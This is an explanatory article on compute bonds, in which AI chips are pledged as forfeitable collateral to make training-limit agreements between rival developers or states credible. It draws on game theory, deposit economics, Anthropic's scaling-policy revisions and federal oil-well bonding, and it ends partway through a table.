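# Compute as bonded collateral in agreements between AI developers

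## What is a compute bond, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A compute bond is a stock of AI chips, or access to them, that a company or state pledges as collateral for a promise about AI and loses if it breaks that promise. It is meant to make promises between rivals believable. There is no public record of anyone posting such a bond, and the idea has been discussed only in a few passages of policy research from 2025 and 2026.

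Suppose two companies are racing to build the most capable AI system. Both worry about going too fast, so they agree to limit the computation each uses to train any one system. Each then ships 20,000 of its chips to a data centre in a neutral third country. The companies keep using those chips over the network, much as they would use chips in a rented building at home. But if inspectors establish that one company has exceeded the limit, the data centre cuts off its access and the company permanently loses its chips.

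*Compute* here means the computing power that AI models need, which comes mainly from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. In a *training run*, a developer makes a model by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. *Frontier developers* are the few companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train the most capable models. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they take, in units called FLOP. If the two companies set their limit at 10^27 FLOP, either could reach it in about 116 days with 100,000 chips running constantly, each performing 10^15 operations a second.

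Proposals for AI treaties commonly include limits of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a pact led by the United States and China, sets its training limits in FLOP and relies on chip tracking to check them. Chips are attractive for this because they are physical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that hardware is easier to control than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms.

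### Why a promise is not enough

Call the companies A and B, and let each score the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B keeps to the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A breaks it** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A scores one point more by breaking the limit, whatever B does: 4 instead of 3 if B keeps to it, and 2 instead of 1 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both break the limit and end up with 2, though both would rather have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise doesn't solve it because it doesn't change the scores.

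The scores may be too pessimistic. A company that fears what it is building might prefer joint restraint to winning alone. In that case A's 3 and 4 would be swapped, and A would keep to the limit as long as it trusted B to do the same. But B can't see A's scores, and A would say it wanted joint restraint even if it only wanted B to slow down.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, defines a credible commitment as a pledge that the other side believes. In game theory, the other side believes a pledge if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. A bond tries to make keeping the pledge rational by imposing a loss on the developer that posted it if that developer cheats. This works only if the loss, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, is larger than the gain from cheating.

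### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers already promise restraint, and the best-known of these promises shows what can happen when no collateral backs them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy rested on what Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay its work if necessary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counts such commitments as a key part of the industry's safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*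 describes the pledge as covering deployment as well as development.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced all this with version 3.0, which drops the unilateral pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons, including that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models appear before such studies finish. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, citing a RAND report that describes the top standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

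Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself puts more weight on competition, attributing the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. The new policy therefore sets out recommendations for the whole industry but adds that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

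Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well in the lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety but Anthropic can't yet. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as any company without a policy would be. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

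The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its commitments by making this change, and that some now regard all such commitments from AI labs as worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

It is arguable whether Anthropic "broke" its pledge, since it changed the policy in public, with reasons, before it reached the levels where it expected the old terms to become unworkable. But the change shows the weakness of a bare promise, because the company that owed the pause could also cancel it. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance. No competitor or government has to agree, and the only penalty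 for a change is any damage to the company's reputation. The pledge did have some force while keeping it cost little. Anthropic switched on a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, under the old policy, and says the cost was reasonable. It changed the policy when the later stages began to look very expensive.

A bond from Anthropic alone in 2023 probably would not have saved the pledge. Dropping the pledge would have cost the company more, but its competitors would still have been free to carry on, and its argument against pausing alone would have been just as good. It probably would never have put up the chips. A bond from its competitors, with someone to check on them, would answer Anthropic's stated worry, because its conditional promises depend on that sort of evidence, which is currently missing. A compute bond therefore makes most sense as security for a mutual promise. There is some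 demand for such promises. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

A compute bond would not solve the problem of ambiguous thresholds. If a company's own scientists can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, no outsider can fairly confiscate the company's chips over it. That is one reason to start with a numerical limit on computation, as the made-up case does.

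### The parts of a bond

Anyone drafting a compute bond has to assign four roles. The *pledger* is the company or state that puts up the chips as collateral. The *custodian* controls the chips, and its control might be physical (it runs the building), legal (it holds title) or cryptographic (the chips stop working without its key). The *verifier* checks whether the pledger is keeping the agreement. The *adjudicator* decides whether the evidence justifies taking the chips, and could be a court, a panel or an automatic rule. One body could be both verifier and adjudicator, though a pledger would have good reason to object.

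The *forfeiture condition* is the exact event that makes the pledger lose its bond, which in the made-up case is a training run of more than 10^27 FLOP. The pledger may lose all the chips or only some. *Release* is the date or event on which a pledger that has kept its word gets the chips back. Setting it is harder than it sounds, because a pledger that means to cheat can wait until it has the chips back.

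*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, divides such agreements into rules, institutions that penalise violations, and technical means of catching them. A compute bond is a form of penalty, so it still needs clear rules and a working way to detect when they are broken.

A bond differs from a fine, which is imposed after an offence and must then be collected from an offender who may appeal, stall or refuse. Between rival states, there may be nobody able to impose or collect a fine. With a bond, the pledger gives up sole control of the asset before anything goes wrong, so it is the pledger who has to get it back.

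A compute bond does nearly the opposite of what insurance does. An insurer takes on a loss that would otherwise fall on the insured, which is useful for paying victims but can make the insured less careful. A bond is meant to impose a loss on the party that posted it if that party breaks the agreement. It doesn't have to compensate anyone. A custodian that destroyed the forfeited chips would deter violations as well as one that gave them to the injured rival, and perhaps better, since the rival would have no reason to invent a violation.

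A compute bond most closely resembles an ordinary loan secured on chips. NeuronFeed's *General Compute secures $400 million inference chip-backed loan from Upper90* describes one such loan, in which a cloud start-up borrowed from an investment firm and put up chips for running AI models as collateral. The borrower gets cash and can lose the chips if it fails to repay, so the lender cares about their resale value. Under a compute bond, the pledger gets no cash and can lose the chips because of its conduct. The bond therefore relies on how much the loss would hurt the pledger, regardless of what the chips would sell for.

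### Where the idea comes from

The idea appears in one paragraph of the Oxford report. Harack and colleagues discuss neutral data centres, which a third country or an international body would run and both sides would inspect. The centres would mainly be used to check each side's computations without exposing its secrets. But the report also considers moving large amounts of ordinary AI work there, and lists four advantages of doing so. The last is that compute a state would lose if the agreement ended is "a credible commitment mechanism". A state that left the agreement couldn't keep all the chips it had in the neutral centre. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might increase their shares gradually and at the same pace, reassuring each other as they go.

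The arrangement in Harack and colleagues' paragraph is not yet a full bond, because it has no forfeiture condition and no adjudicator. The loss follows from the end of the agreement, so a state that cheated in secret and stayed in would, on this account, lose nothing. A few pages later they describe an arrangement closer to pledging access, in which a state's chips at home run only with a licence from the verifier. They think this could also serve as a commitment, particularly if both sides accepted it, and compare it to the mutual vulnerability on which nuclear deterrence rests.

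Patell and Guest, who cite that discussion, come closer to describing a bond in a short section on escrow, in which a third party holds assets for the contracting parties. They class escrow as a "reducible cost", one that a state incurs up front and recovers by behaving well. They are writing about a US government promise not to use powerful AI to destroy another country's sovereignty, which is a much broader commitment than a limit on training.

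Patell and Guest turn to compute to solve the problem of release. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the day after. An indefinite deposit would avoid this, but few governments would lock up something valuable forever. Chips are unusual because their owner can use them remotely. The United States could keep them indefinitely in a jurisdiction it has little control over and still train and run models on them. If it broke its word, the host might seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest call compute "a promising candidate" for this reason.

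They say it is unclear how large the deposit should be. It has to be large enough to deter violations but small enough to be politically possible, and a deposit that looks huge today may look trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. A country strong enough to overrun its adversaries might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. They classify escrow as a speculative mechanism and think it "very unlikely" that the United States would agree today to give up sovereignty in this way.

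Neither text describes rival developers posting chips as collateral for a promise to limit training, so that case is an extension of both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes the closest other arrangement between states, a mutual veto in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI compute through devices attached to the chips.

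*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) has since used the phrase "compute bonds" for a different arrangement, in which AI agents, programs that act on their own in a market, would deposit processor time and forfeit it if they broke a contract. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), companies that deploy such agents post a bond and lose it in proportion to the harm their agents verifiably cause. In return, their liability is limited to the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. Rival AI developers who posted compute bonds would benefit from each other's restraint rather than from a cap on liability.

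## When does a forfeitable deposit make a promise credible?

A deposit makes a promise credible if the pledger expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. In the made-up race between companies A and B, each gains one point by breaking the training limit, whatever the other does. Suppose each has pledged chips that it values at two points, and a company that breaks the limit always loses its chips. Breaking the limit then leaves a company one point worse off than keeping to it.

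| | B keeps to the limit | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 2 |
| **A breaks it** | A 2, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

A now does better by keeping to the limit whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if B keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both keep to the limit and get 3 without losing their chips, even though neither company has become more public-spirited.

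A company can gain by giving someone else the power to hurt it. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his theory of bargaining on this point, arguing in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer's hold over an opponent can come from "the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, an army burns the bridges behind it, so its enemy knows it can't retreat and will have to fight. A deposit is less binding, because the pledger can still break its word if it is willing to lose the deposit.

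### Which costs change the incentive to cheat

An expensive gesture doesn't necessarily bind anyone. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) draws the usual distinction. Leaders *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public commitment that voters will hold them to. They *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars of international relations had often confused.

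A sunk cost can signal that a developer is serious about a promise, but it doesn't change the developer's incentive to keep it. Suppose a developer could gain $20 billion by cheating on a limit, and it destroys $10 billion of its own chips to show that it is serious. It ends up $10 billion down if it keeps to the limit and $10 billion up if it cheats. Cheating still pays $20 billion more than honesty, because the chips are lost either way. If the developer had instead pledged $30 billion of chips that it was sure to lose by cheating, honesty would cost it nothing and cheating would leave it $10 billion down.

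Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that Fearon's two types of costly signal don't cover every case. The sender can incur a cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on what the sender does after signaling. These two distinctions give four kinds of cost, shown here with examples from AI.

| | The sender pays whatever it does | The cost depends on what the sender does |
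|---|---|---|
| **Now** | *Sunk cost*: destroying some of its chips | *Reducible cost*: handing over chips that it gets back if it behaves |
| **Later** | *Installment cost*: a binding duty to fund inspectors for ten years | *Tied hands*: a public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break |

Only the costs in the right-hand column change the incentive to cheat. Those on the left cancel out, as the destroyed chips did.

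Quek was writing mainly about threats. A government that builds bomb shelters pays at once but would suffer less in a war, so its threat to fight becomes easier to believe. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base, which Quek counts as a reducible cost. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of restraint, where a state recovers its cost by holding back. A compute bond fits this description, but a pledger that can keep using its chips remotely gives up fairly little at the start. Nearly all of the bond's credibility then comes from the later loss, and in that respect it is closer to tied hands.

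There is some evidence that people find reducible costs persuasive. Quek ran four experiments in 2017 with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory. Every kind of signal made the threat more credible when its cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. It isn't clear how far this applies to AI developers promising restraint. If it does, a small bond might reassure a rival without being large enough to stop the pledger from cheating.

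### When cheating may go unnoticed

In the game between A and B, a cheat always loses its chips. Real cheats sometimes escape, and economists who study crime have worked out how that affects the size of the deposit needed. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) models an official who can gain a certain amount from a bribe and runs a certain risk of being caught. The government can deter the official by paying a wage high enough to make the job worth keeping, and it can recoup the expense by charging recruits an entrance fee. A recruit who has paid to enter a well-paid job, and would lose it for taking a bribe, has in effect posted a bond.

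In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) state that a worker who posts a deposit will behave if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from shirking or stealing, divided by the probability of being caught. The deposit therefore has to be at least twice the gain if the employer catches half of all cheats, and at least a hundred times the gain if it catches one in a hundred.

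Monitoring costs money and, in their simplest model, a deposit doesn't. This implies, strangely, that an employer should spend nothing on catching cheats and demand an enormous deposit instead. They compare this to an earlier economist's recommendation that governments "hang tax evaders with probability zero". If the same were true of AI, a small chance of catching a secret training run would be enough if the bond was huge, and nobody would need to build elaborate inspection systems.

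Employers rarely asked new staff for explicit deposits and relied on monitoring instead. Dickens and colleagues report that in 1983 about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, even on a fairly narrow definition, and that businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security. Workers' lack of cash can't be the whole explanation for the rarity of deposits, since employers didn't ask even for the cash workers had.

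Another possible explanation is that the employer can't be trusted with the deposit, because it has a reason to accuse honest workers and keep their money. Dickens and colleagues point out that even if forfeited deposits went to charity, the employer could still threaten to have a worker's deposit forfeited unless the worker accepted lower pay. They doubt that this problem restricts the typical employer much, and they put more weight on laws against penalty clauses and on the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

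The worry is more serious between rival AI developers. An employer usually wants to keep its staff, whereas a developer might welcome a rival's loss of chips. If the custodian destroyed forfeited chips, the pledger's rival couldn't profit from them directly, but if it could trigger a forfeiture, it could still use the threat to extract concessions on something else. A sensible pledger would therefore want to know who controls the forfeiture decision before agreeing to a large bond.

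### The smallest bond that deters and the largest that anyone would post

These considerations can be written as two inequalities. For a single year, let *G* be what the pledger would gain by cheating. Let *q* be the detection probability, the chance that the verifier finds the violation and proves it well enough to cause forfeiture. Let *f* be the chance that a compliant pledger loses its bond anyway, through error or bad faith. Let *B* be the value of the bond to the pledger.

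An honest pledger expects to lose *fB*. A cheat gains *G* and expects to lose *qB*. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when −*fB* ≥ *G* − *qB*, which rearranges to

B ≥ G / (q − f)

If wrongful forfeiture never happens, *f* is zero and the rule reduces to the one Dickens and colleagues give. If it does happen, honesty offers less protection against losing the bond, so the bond has to be larger. If honest pledgers lose their bonds as often as cheats do, no bond is large enough to deter cheating.

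The pledger also has to be willing to join. Let *V* be what the agreement is worth to it each year, compared with having no agreement. Let *k* be the annual carrying cost of each dollar of bond. For a cash deposit, *k* is the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. For chips that the pledger goes on using, it is the cost of running them somewhere less convenient and less secure. A pledger that means to keep its word still pays *kB* a year and expects to lose another *fB*, so it joins only if *V* ≥ (*f* + *k*)*B*, or

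B ≤ V / (f + k)

These figures are invented to illustrate the inequalities. Suppose cheating would bring a developer $20 billion, the verifier would catch and prove a violation half the time, and an honest developer has a 2% chance each year of losing its bond. The smallest bond that deters cheating is then $20 billion divided by 0.48 (0.50 minus 0.02), or about $41.7 billion. Suppose also that the agreement is worth $5 billion a year to the developer and the carrying cost is 8%. The largest bond it would post is then $5 billion divided by 0.10 (0.08 plus 0.02), or $50 billion, so a $45 billion bond would deter cheating and still be worth posting.

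There isn't much room for error. The table changes the assumptions and leaves everything else as it was.

| What changes | Smallest bond that deters | Largest bond the developer would post | Does any bond work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $41.7bn | $50bn | Yes |
| Detection falls from 50% to 30% | $71.4bn | $50bn | No |
| Wrongful forfeiture rises from 2% to 5% | $44.4bn | $38.5bn | No |
| The gain from cheating doubles to $40bn | $83.3bn | $50bn | No |
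| Detection falls to 30%, but the carrying cost falls to 2% | $71.4bn | $125bn | Yes |

With the original figures, a bond can work only if the chance of detection is at least 42% and the risk of wrongful forfeiture stays below 3.6% a year. The agreement is much more sensitive to wrongful forfeiture than to missed violations, because a higher risk of wrongful forfeiture both raises the minimum workable bond and lowers the maximum. A verifier that accepted weaker evidence to catch more violations could easily narrow the range of workable bonds.

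The inequalities also show why a huge bond can't make up for poor detection here. Even if the adjudicator never made a mistake, at 30% detection the minimum bond would be $66.7 billion and the maximum $62.5 billion, so no bond would work. In the simplest model of the workplace, the employer can demand as large a deposit as it likes because leaving the money there costs the worker nothing. Here the bond has a carrying cost, which limits how large it can be. The last row of the table is therefore the best argument in this arithmetic for pledging chips instead of cash, because a pledger that can keep using its chips cheaply can afford a bond large enough to compensate for mediocre inspection.

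Put together, the inequalities say that a workable bond exists only if

V / G ≥ (f + k) / (q − f)

The result does not depend on the size of the bond, so if the agreement is worth too little compared with the temptation to break it, negotiating a different amount won't help. The parties would have to improve detection, reduce mistakes, make the bond cheaper to carry or choose a different agreement.

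Holding the bond for longer can partly replace better inspection, because a violation might leave traces that inspectors could find later. If inspectors had a 30% chance of proving a violation in each of two years, and the developer couldn't withdraw its pledged chips in the meantime, the total chance of being caught would be 51%. The chance of wrongful forfeiture over the same period would be about 4%. The smallest bond that would deter a violation would then fall from $71.4 billion to about $42.5 billion, back within the range the developer would accept.

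A developer caught cheating may also lose the agreement itself. If forfeiture would end an agreement with four years left, worth $5 billion a year to the developer, cheating would cost it another $20 billion, without discounting future years. With the original figures, the minimum bond would then fall by $20 billion, to about $21.7 billion. The smaller bond is enough only if the other side would actually end the agreement. It might rather continue with a partner that had cheated once than return to an unrestricted race.

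### Getting rivals to post together

One company's bond can make its own promise believable, but it can't reassure that company about its rivals. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studies how trading partners support exchange by putting something valuable at risk as a "hostage". He distinguishes credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. His advice on choosing a hostage is relevant to whether chips are suitable.

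In *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2007) designed a deposit that binds nobody unless everyone pays it. They had climate treaties in mind, where every country benefits if all cut emissions, but each would rather leave the work to the others, and no world government can punish those that do. Before anyone contributes, each country decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all pay, the institution later refunds each country that contributes its agreed share and keeps the other deposits. If any country declines, the institution refunds every deposit and the countries carry on as they would have without the scheme.

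Suppose five countries can each spend money on cutting emissions, and every dollar spent gives each country 40 cents of benefit. If each spends $10 billion, each receives $20 billion of benefit and comes out $10 billion ahead. But a country that spends nothing while the others contribute saves $10 billion and loses only $4 billion of benefit, so it gains $6 billion by free-riding. Gerber and Wichardt prove that any deposit larger than this gain from free-riding makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do. In their notation, the deposit must exceed (*a* − *b*)*c*, where *a* is a country's cost per unit contributed, *b* is its own benefit from that unit and *c* is its agreed share.

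The refund rule matters as much as the size of the deposit. A country that pays its deposit gets it back if the others don't pay, so it risks nothing by going first. This protection is close to what Anthropic said was missing when it declined to commit unilaterally. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes unilateral from multilateral commitments and unconditional from conditional ones, and this deposit is both multilateral and conditional. The institution's job is also fairly easy, because it only has to refuse when a country asks for a forfeited deposit back.

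If the institution keeps even a small fee, going first is no longer free. Gerber and Wichardt show that only two outcomes are then stable: everyone pays the deposit, or nobody does. A country that expects the others to refuse will refuse too, because otherwise it would lose the fee for nothing. Chip deposits would have this problem from the start, because moving 20,000 chips to another country and back costs money and interrupts work. The rivals would have to agree first and then ship their chips together, or find a custody arrangement that leaves the chips in place until everyone has signed.

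A country also needs the money for its deposit and its contribution at the same time, so in the example above, a country with $16 billion to spare could promise to contribute at most $10 billion. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting an ambitious target into smaller steps, with yearly or even monthly refunds that can fund the next deposit. In the later published version of their paper, *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, the institution refunds each player as soon as that player has contributed.

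Quick refunds suit a climate treaty better than an AI agreement. Once a country has cut this year's emissions, it has kept this year's promise and can safely get its money back. But a developer could keep to a training limit all year and exceed it the day after getting its chips back, which is the problem of release again.

Gerber and Wichardt would make each depositor prove that it had contributed, which spares the institution most of the monitoring, but this rule is also hard to apply to AI developers. A country can point to a power station it has closed, while it is much harder for a developer to prove that it did *not* train a model somewhere. If developers lost their bonds whenever they couldn't prove this, more cheats would lose their chips, but so would more honest developers, and the arithmetic above shows that the scheme is very sensitive to such errors.

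### Patell and Guest's model

Patell and Guest analyse a larger temptation, the one facing a country (State A) that powerful AI is about to make dominant. State A may be *restrained*, in which case it would gain nothing by using its dominance against its rival, State B, or *aggressive*, in which case it would gain an amount they call V_D. Only State A knows which type it is.

State A moves first by choosing how much to pledge, *m*. State B sees the pledge and decides whether to start a war while it still has a chance. If it waits, State A becomes dominant and chooses whether to exploit its position. Each side loses *c* in a war, and State B loses V_B, which is larger than *c*, if it waits and State A exploits it. The payoffs for a pledge that works like an escrow deposit are as follows.

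| What happens | State A gets | State B gets |
|---|---|---|
| State B starts a war | −c − m | −c |
| State B waits and State A exploits its dominance | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
| State B waits and State A holds back | 0 | 0 |

We can solve the game by working backward from the last move, when State A decides whether to exploit its dominance. A restrained State A never does, since it would lose its pledge for nothing. An aggressive one would gain V_D but lose its pledge, *m*, so it exploits its dominance if V_D − *m* is above zero. If V_D is 100, a pledge of 110 deters it because exploitation would leave it 10 worse off, but a pledge of 60 doesn't because it would still come out 40 ahead. The pledge must therefore be at least V_D for both kinds of state to hold back. State B can foresee this, so a large enough pledge also removes its reason to start a war.

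State B can't tell from the pledge whether it is facing a trustworthy state or an aggressive one, because both post the same pledge. In the basic model, there is no bond that only a trustworthy state would post. If State B trusted every state that posted the pledge, an aggressive state would post it too. It would avoid a war and, once dominant, could either exploit its position or keep its deposit, whichever was better for it.

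Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state might be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival could catch up, that it would prefer an early war to holding back. Such a state might refuse a pledge that a restrained state would accept, and its refusal would help show which states are trustworthy. But the pledge would have to be at least V_D, the gain from exploitation, plus the cost of the war. If the gain is 100 and a war would cost 20, the pledge has to be at least 120, whereas 100 is enough to make an aggressive state without that fear act as if it were trustworthy.

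In this model, a state that exploits its dominance always loses its deposit. This assumption is reasonable if the violation is the conquest of another country, which would be hard to miss, though State A might be strong enough to take its deposit back. It is less reasonable for a training run in a hidden data centre. With the detection and error rates of the earlier example, the deposit would have to be about 2.1 times the gain from the violation instead of equal to it. The model also assumes that State A pays nothing to keep its deposit in place, so it sets no upper limit on the deposit's size.

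The result also looks more all-or-nothing than it needs to, because every aggressive state in the model would gain the same amount. If State B would lose 20 from a war and 200 from being exploited, it will wait as long as it thinks the chance of exploitation is at most 10%. If possible governments of State A differ in how much they would gain, the pledge only has to deter enough of them to bring the chance down to that level. This supports Patell and Guest's broader view that restraint is easier to demonstrate when the other side is initially unsure about the danger.

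### Would a change of leadership undo the bond?

Patell and Guest worry that a state's intentions can change after it posts its pledge. An election might bring in more aggressive leaders, or the existing ones might grow more ambitious as the state neared dominance. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem* and give a short formal argument that it can make a pledge fail.

In the argument, a restrained State A turns aggressive with probability *p* before it becomes dominant. After seeing the pledge, State B can be only 1 − *p* sure that State A is restrained, so it expects to lose *p* times V_B by waiting. If that is more than what it would lose from a war, it starts one. With the figures just given, State B would start a war if the chance of State A changing its mind were more than 10%.

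This argument doesn't work for the case they apply it to, where both kinds of state pledge at least V_D. The earlier part of their model shows that an aggressive state holds back if it would forfeit a pledge of 110 to gain 100. A state that made the same pledge in good faith and later turned aggressive would hold back for the same reason. State B therefore has no reason to start a war, however likely State A is to turn aggressive. The mistake is to treat the chance that State A becomes aggressive as the chance that it exploits its dominance.

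If a developer posts a large enough bond, its rivals don't have to predict who will be running the company in three years or what those people will believe. This is the main advantage of a bond over a good reputation or a sincere promise. Anthropic's original pledge to pause, for example, lasted only as long as its leaders thought it wise.

A change of leadership does matter if the new leaders expect to gain more from cheating than the parties allowed for when they set the bond. They might expect to gain 150 where their predecessors would have gained 100. Being more afraid of leaving an advantage unused would have the same effect. A change also matters if the new leaders care less about losing the chips, as a president about to leave office might if the loss would fall on a successor. Patell and Guest's more general conclusion, that a pledge adequate today may be inadequate later, is right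 in all these cases. Their separate worry about a power shift is that AI itself could raise the value of cheating for whoever is in charge.

The parties would therefore have to make the bond large enough to deter the plausible future leadership most tempted to cheat, but the current leadership decides how much to post. In the $20 billion example, the developer would post at most $50 billion. That would deter future managers who value cheating at up to $24 billion, but not those who value it at $25 billion.

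## How well have forfeitable bonds worked in other fields?

Forfeitable deposits have worked very well in laboratory games and much less well in American coal and oil fields. The experimenter in a laboratory game sees what every player does and always refunds the right people, whereas officials overseeing the coal and oil bonds had to set the amounts, collect them from companies that objected, and act when a company failed.

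### Deposits in the laboratory

In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a refundable deposit much like the one Gerber and Wichardt designed for climate treaties. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay the deposit, then chose how much to contribute to a public good.

Groups achieved nearly all the gains open to them when the agreement needed every player to join, but the deposit was far less effective, and in some cases disruptive, when only some players had to join.

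Partial agreements are harder, as the earlier example shows, in which every dollar spent on cutting emissions gives each of five countries 40 cents of benefit. If the agreement requires all five to join, a country that stays out stops it from taking effect and gains nothing. If it requires only three countries, each spending $10 billion, each member receives $12 billion of benefit and ends up $2 billion ahead, but each of the two outsiders receives $12 billion without spending anything. A fourth country would be $6 billion ahead if it joined and $12 billion ahead if it didn't. Every country therefore wants to be an outsider, and the deposit can't help because outsiders haven't paid one.

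*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, an experiment reported in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reached a similar conclusion. Subjects could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and breaking it. Enforcing compliance raised compliance significantly when participation was also enforced, but did not raise it otherwise.

A training limit that took effect only if every frontier developer posted a bond would let any one of them block it. If the limit bound only some developers, the others could overtake them, which would be worse for those bound by it than free-riding is for the members of a climate treaty.

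The experiments are better evidence about whether parties will join an agreement than about whether cheating will be detected. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty must be large enough to deter a breach and that the parties must believe someone will impose it. A deposit helps convince them because the institution already holds the money. But the institution still has to know who broke the agreement, and McEvoy treats imperfect monitoring as a separate complication.

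### Oil and gas wells on federal land

A company must post a bond before it drills for oil or gas on US federal land. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases out the land, returns the bond once the company has plugged its wells, removed its equipment and replanted the site. If the company walks away or goes bankrupt, the BLM spends the bond on that work. According to *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the company can either pledge cash, Treasury securities or a similar instrument, or contract with a surety, another firm that takes on the debt if the company defaults.

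For more than sixty years, the minimum bond amounts had little connection with the cost of the work. The minimum was $10,000 for a single lease, set in 1960, and $25,000 for all of an operator's leases in one state, set in 1951. An operator with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 as an operator with ten. An operator could also cover all its federal wells nationwide with a $150,000 bond. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the average nationwide bond came to $671 a well.

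The BLM could demand more than the minimum but seldom did. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 82% of these bonds were at the minimum. The average bond was worth $2,122 a well, while cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000. About 84% of the bonds were probably too small to cover cleanup, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report urges BLM to increase bonds for onshore federal leases*. The BLM was supposed to review each bond every five years, but in most cases where a review called for an increase, it had not obtained one, according to GAO findings reported by Petroleum News.

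By 2023 the bonds averaged about $3,900 a well, roughly 5% of the Bureau of Land Management's estimate of the average clean-up cost, $71,000. Forfeiting the bond was therefore much cheaper than cleaning up the well, but a solvent operator was still legally responsible for the rest of the cost. The bond therefore mattered most once the operator had gone out of business, when it could no longer deter the operator and covered only a small part of the clean-up.

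For a long time, the cost to the government was still small. GAO reported in 2010 that the BLM had spent nearly $4 million since 1988 on cleaning up 295 orphaned wells. Associated Press' *Cleanup of Abandoned Oil, Gas Wells Could Cost US*, on the 2019 audit, put the potential cost much higher, at $46 million to $333 million for almost 2,300 wells that had produced nothing since 2008 and had not been cleaned up. Congress later set aside $250 million for orphaned wells on federal land. These figures don't show how many operators would have cleaned up without a bond, so they are better evidence about whether the bonds could pay for the work than about whether they changed anyone's behaviour.

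In 2024 the BLM raised the minimum lease bond fifteenfold and the minimum statewide bond twentyfold, and abolished the nationwide bond. The table compares the old and new minimums with Taxpayers for Common Sense's estimates of the cost of cleaning up the wells covered by each kind of bond.

| | Bond for one lease | Bond for a whole state |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum before 2024 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
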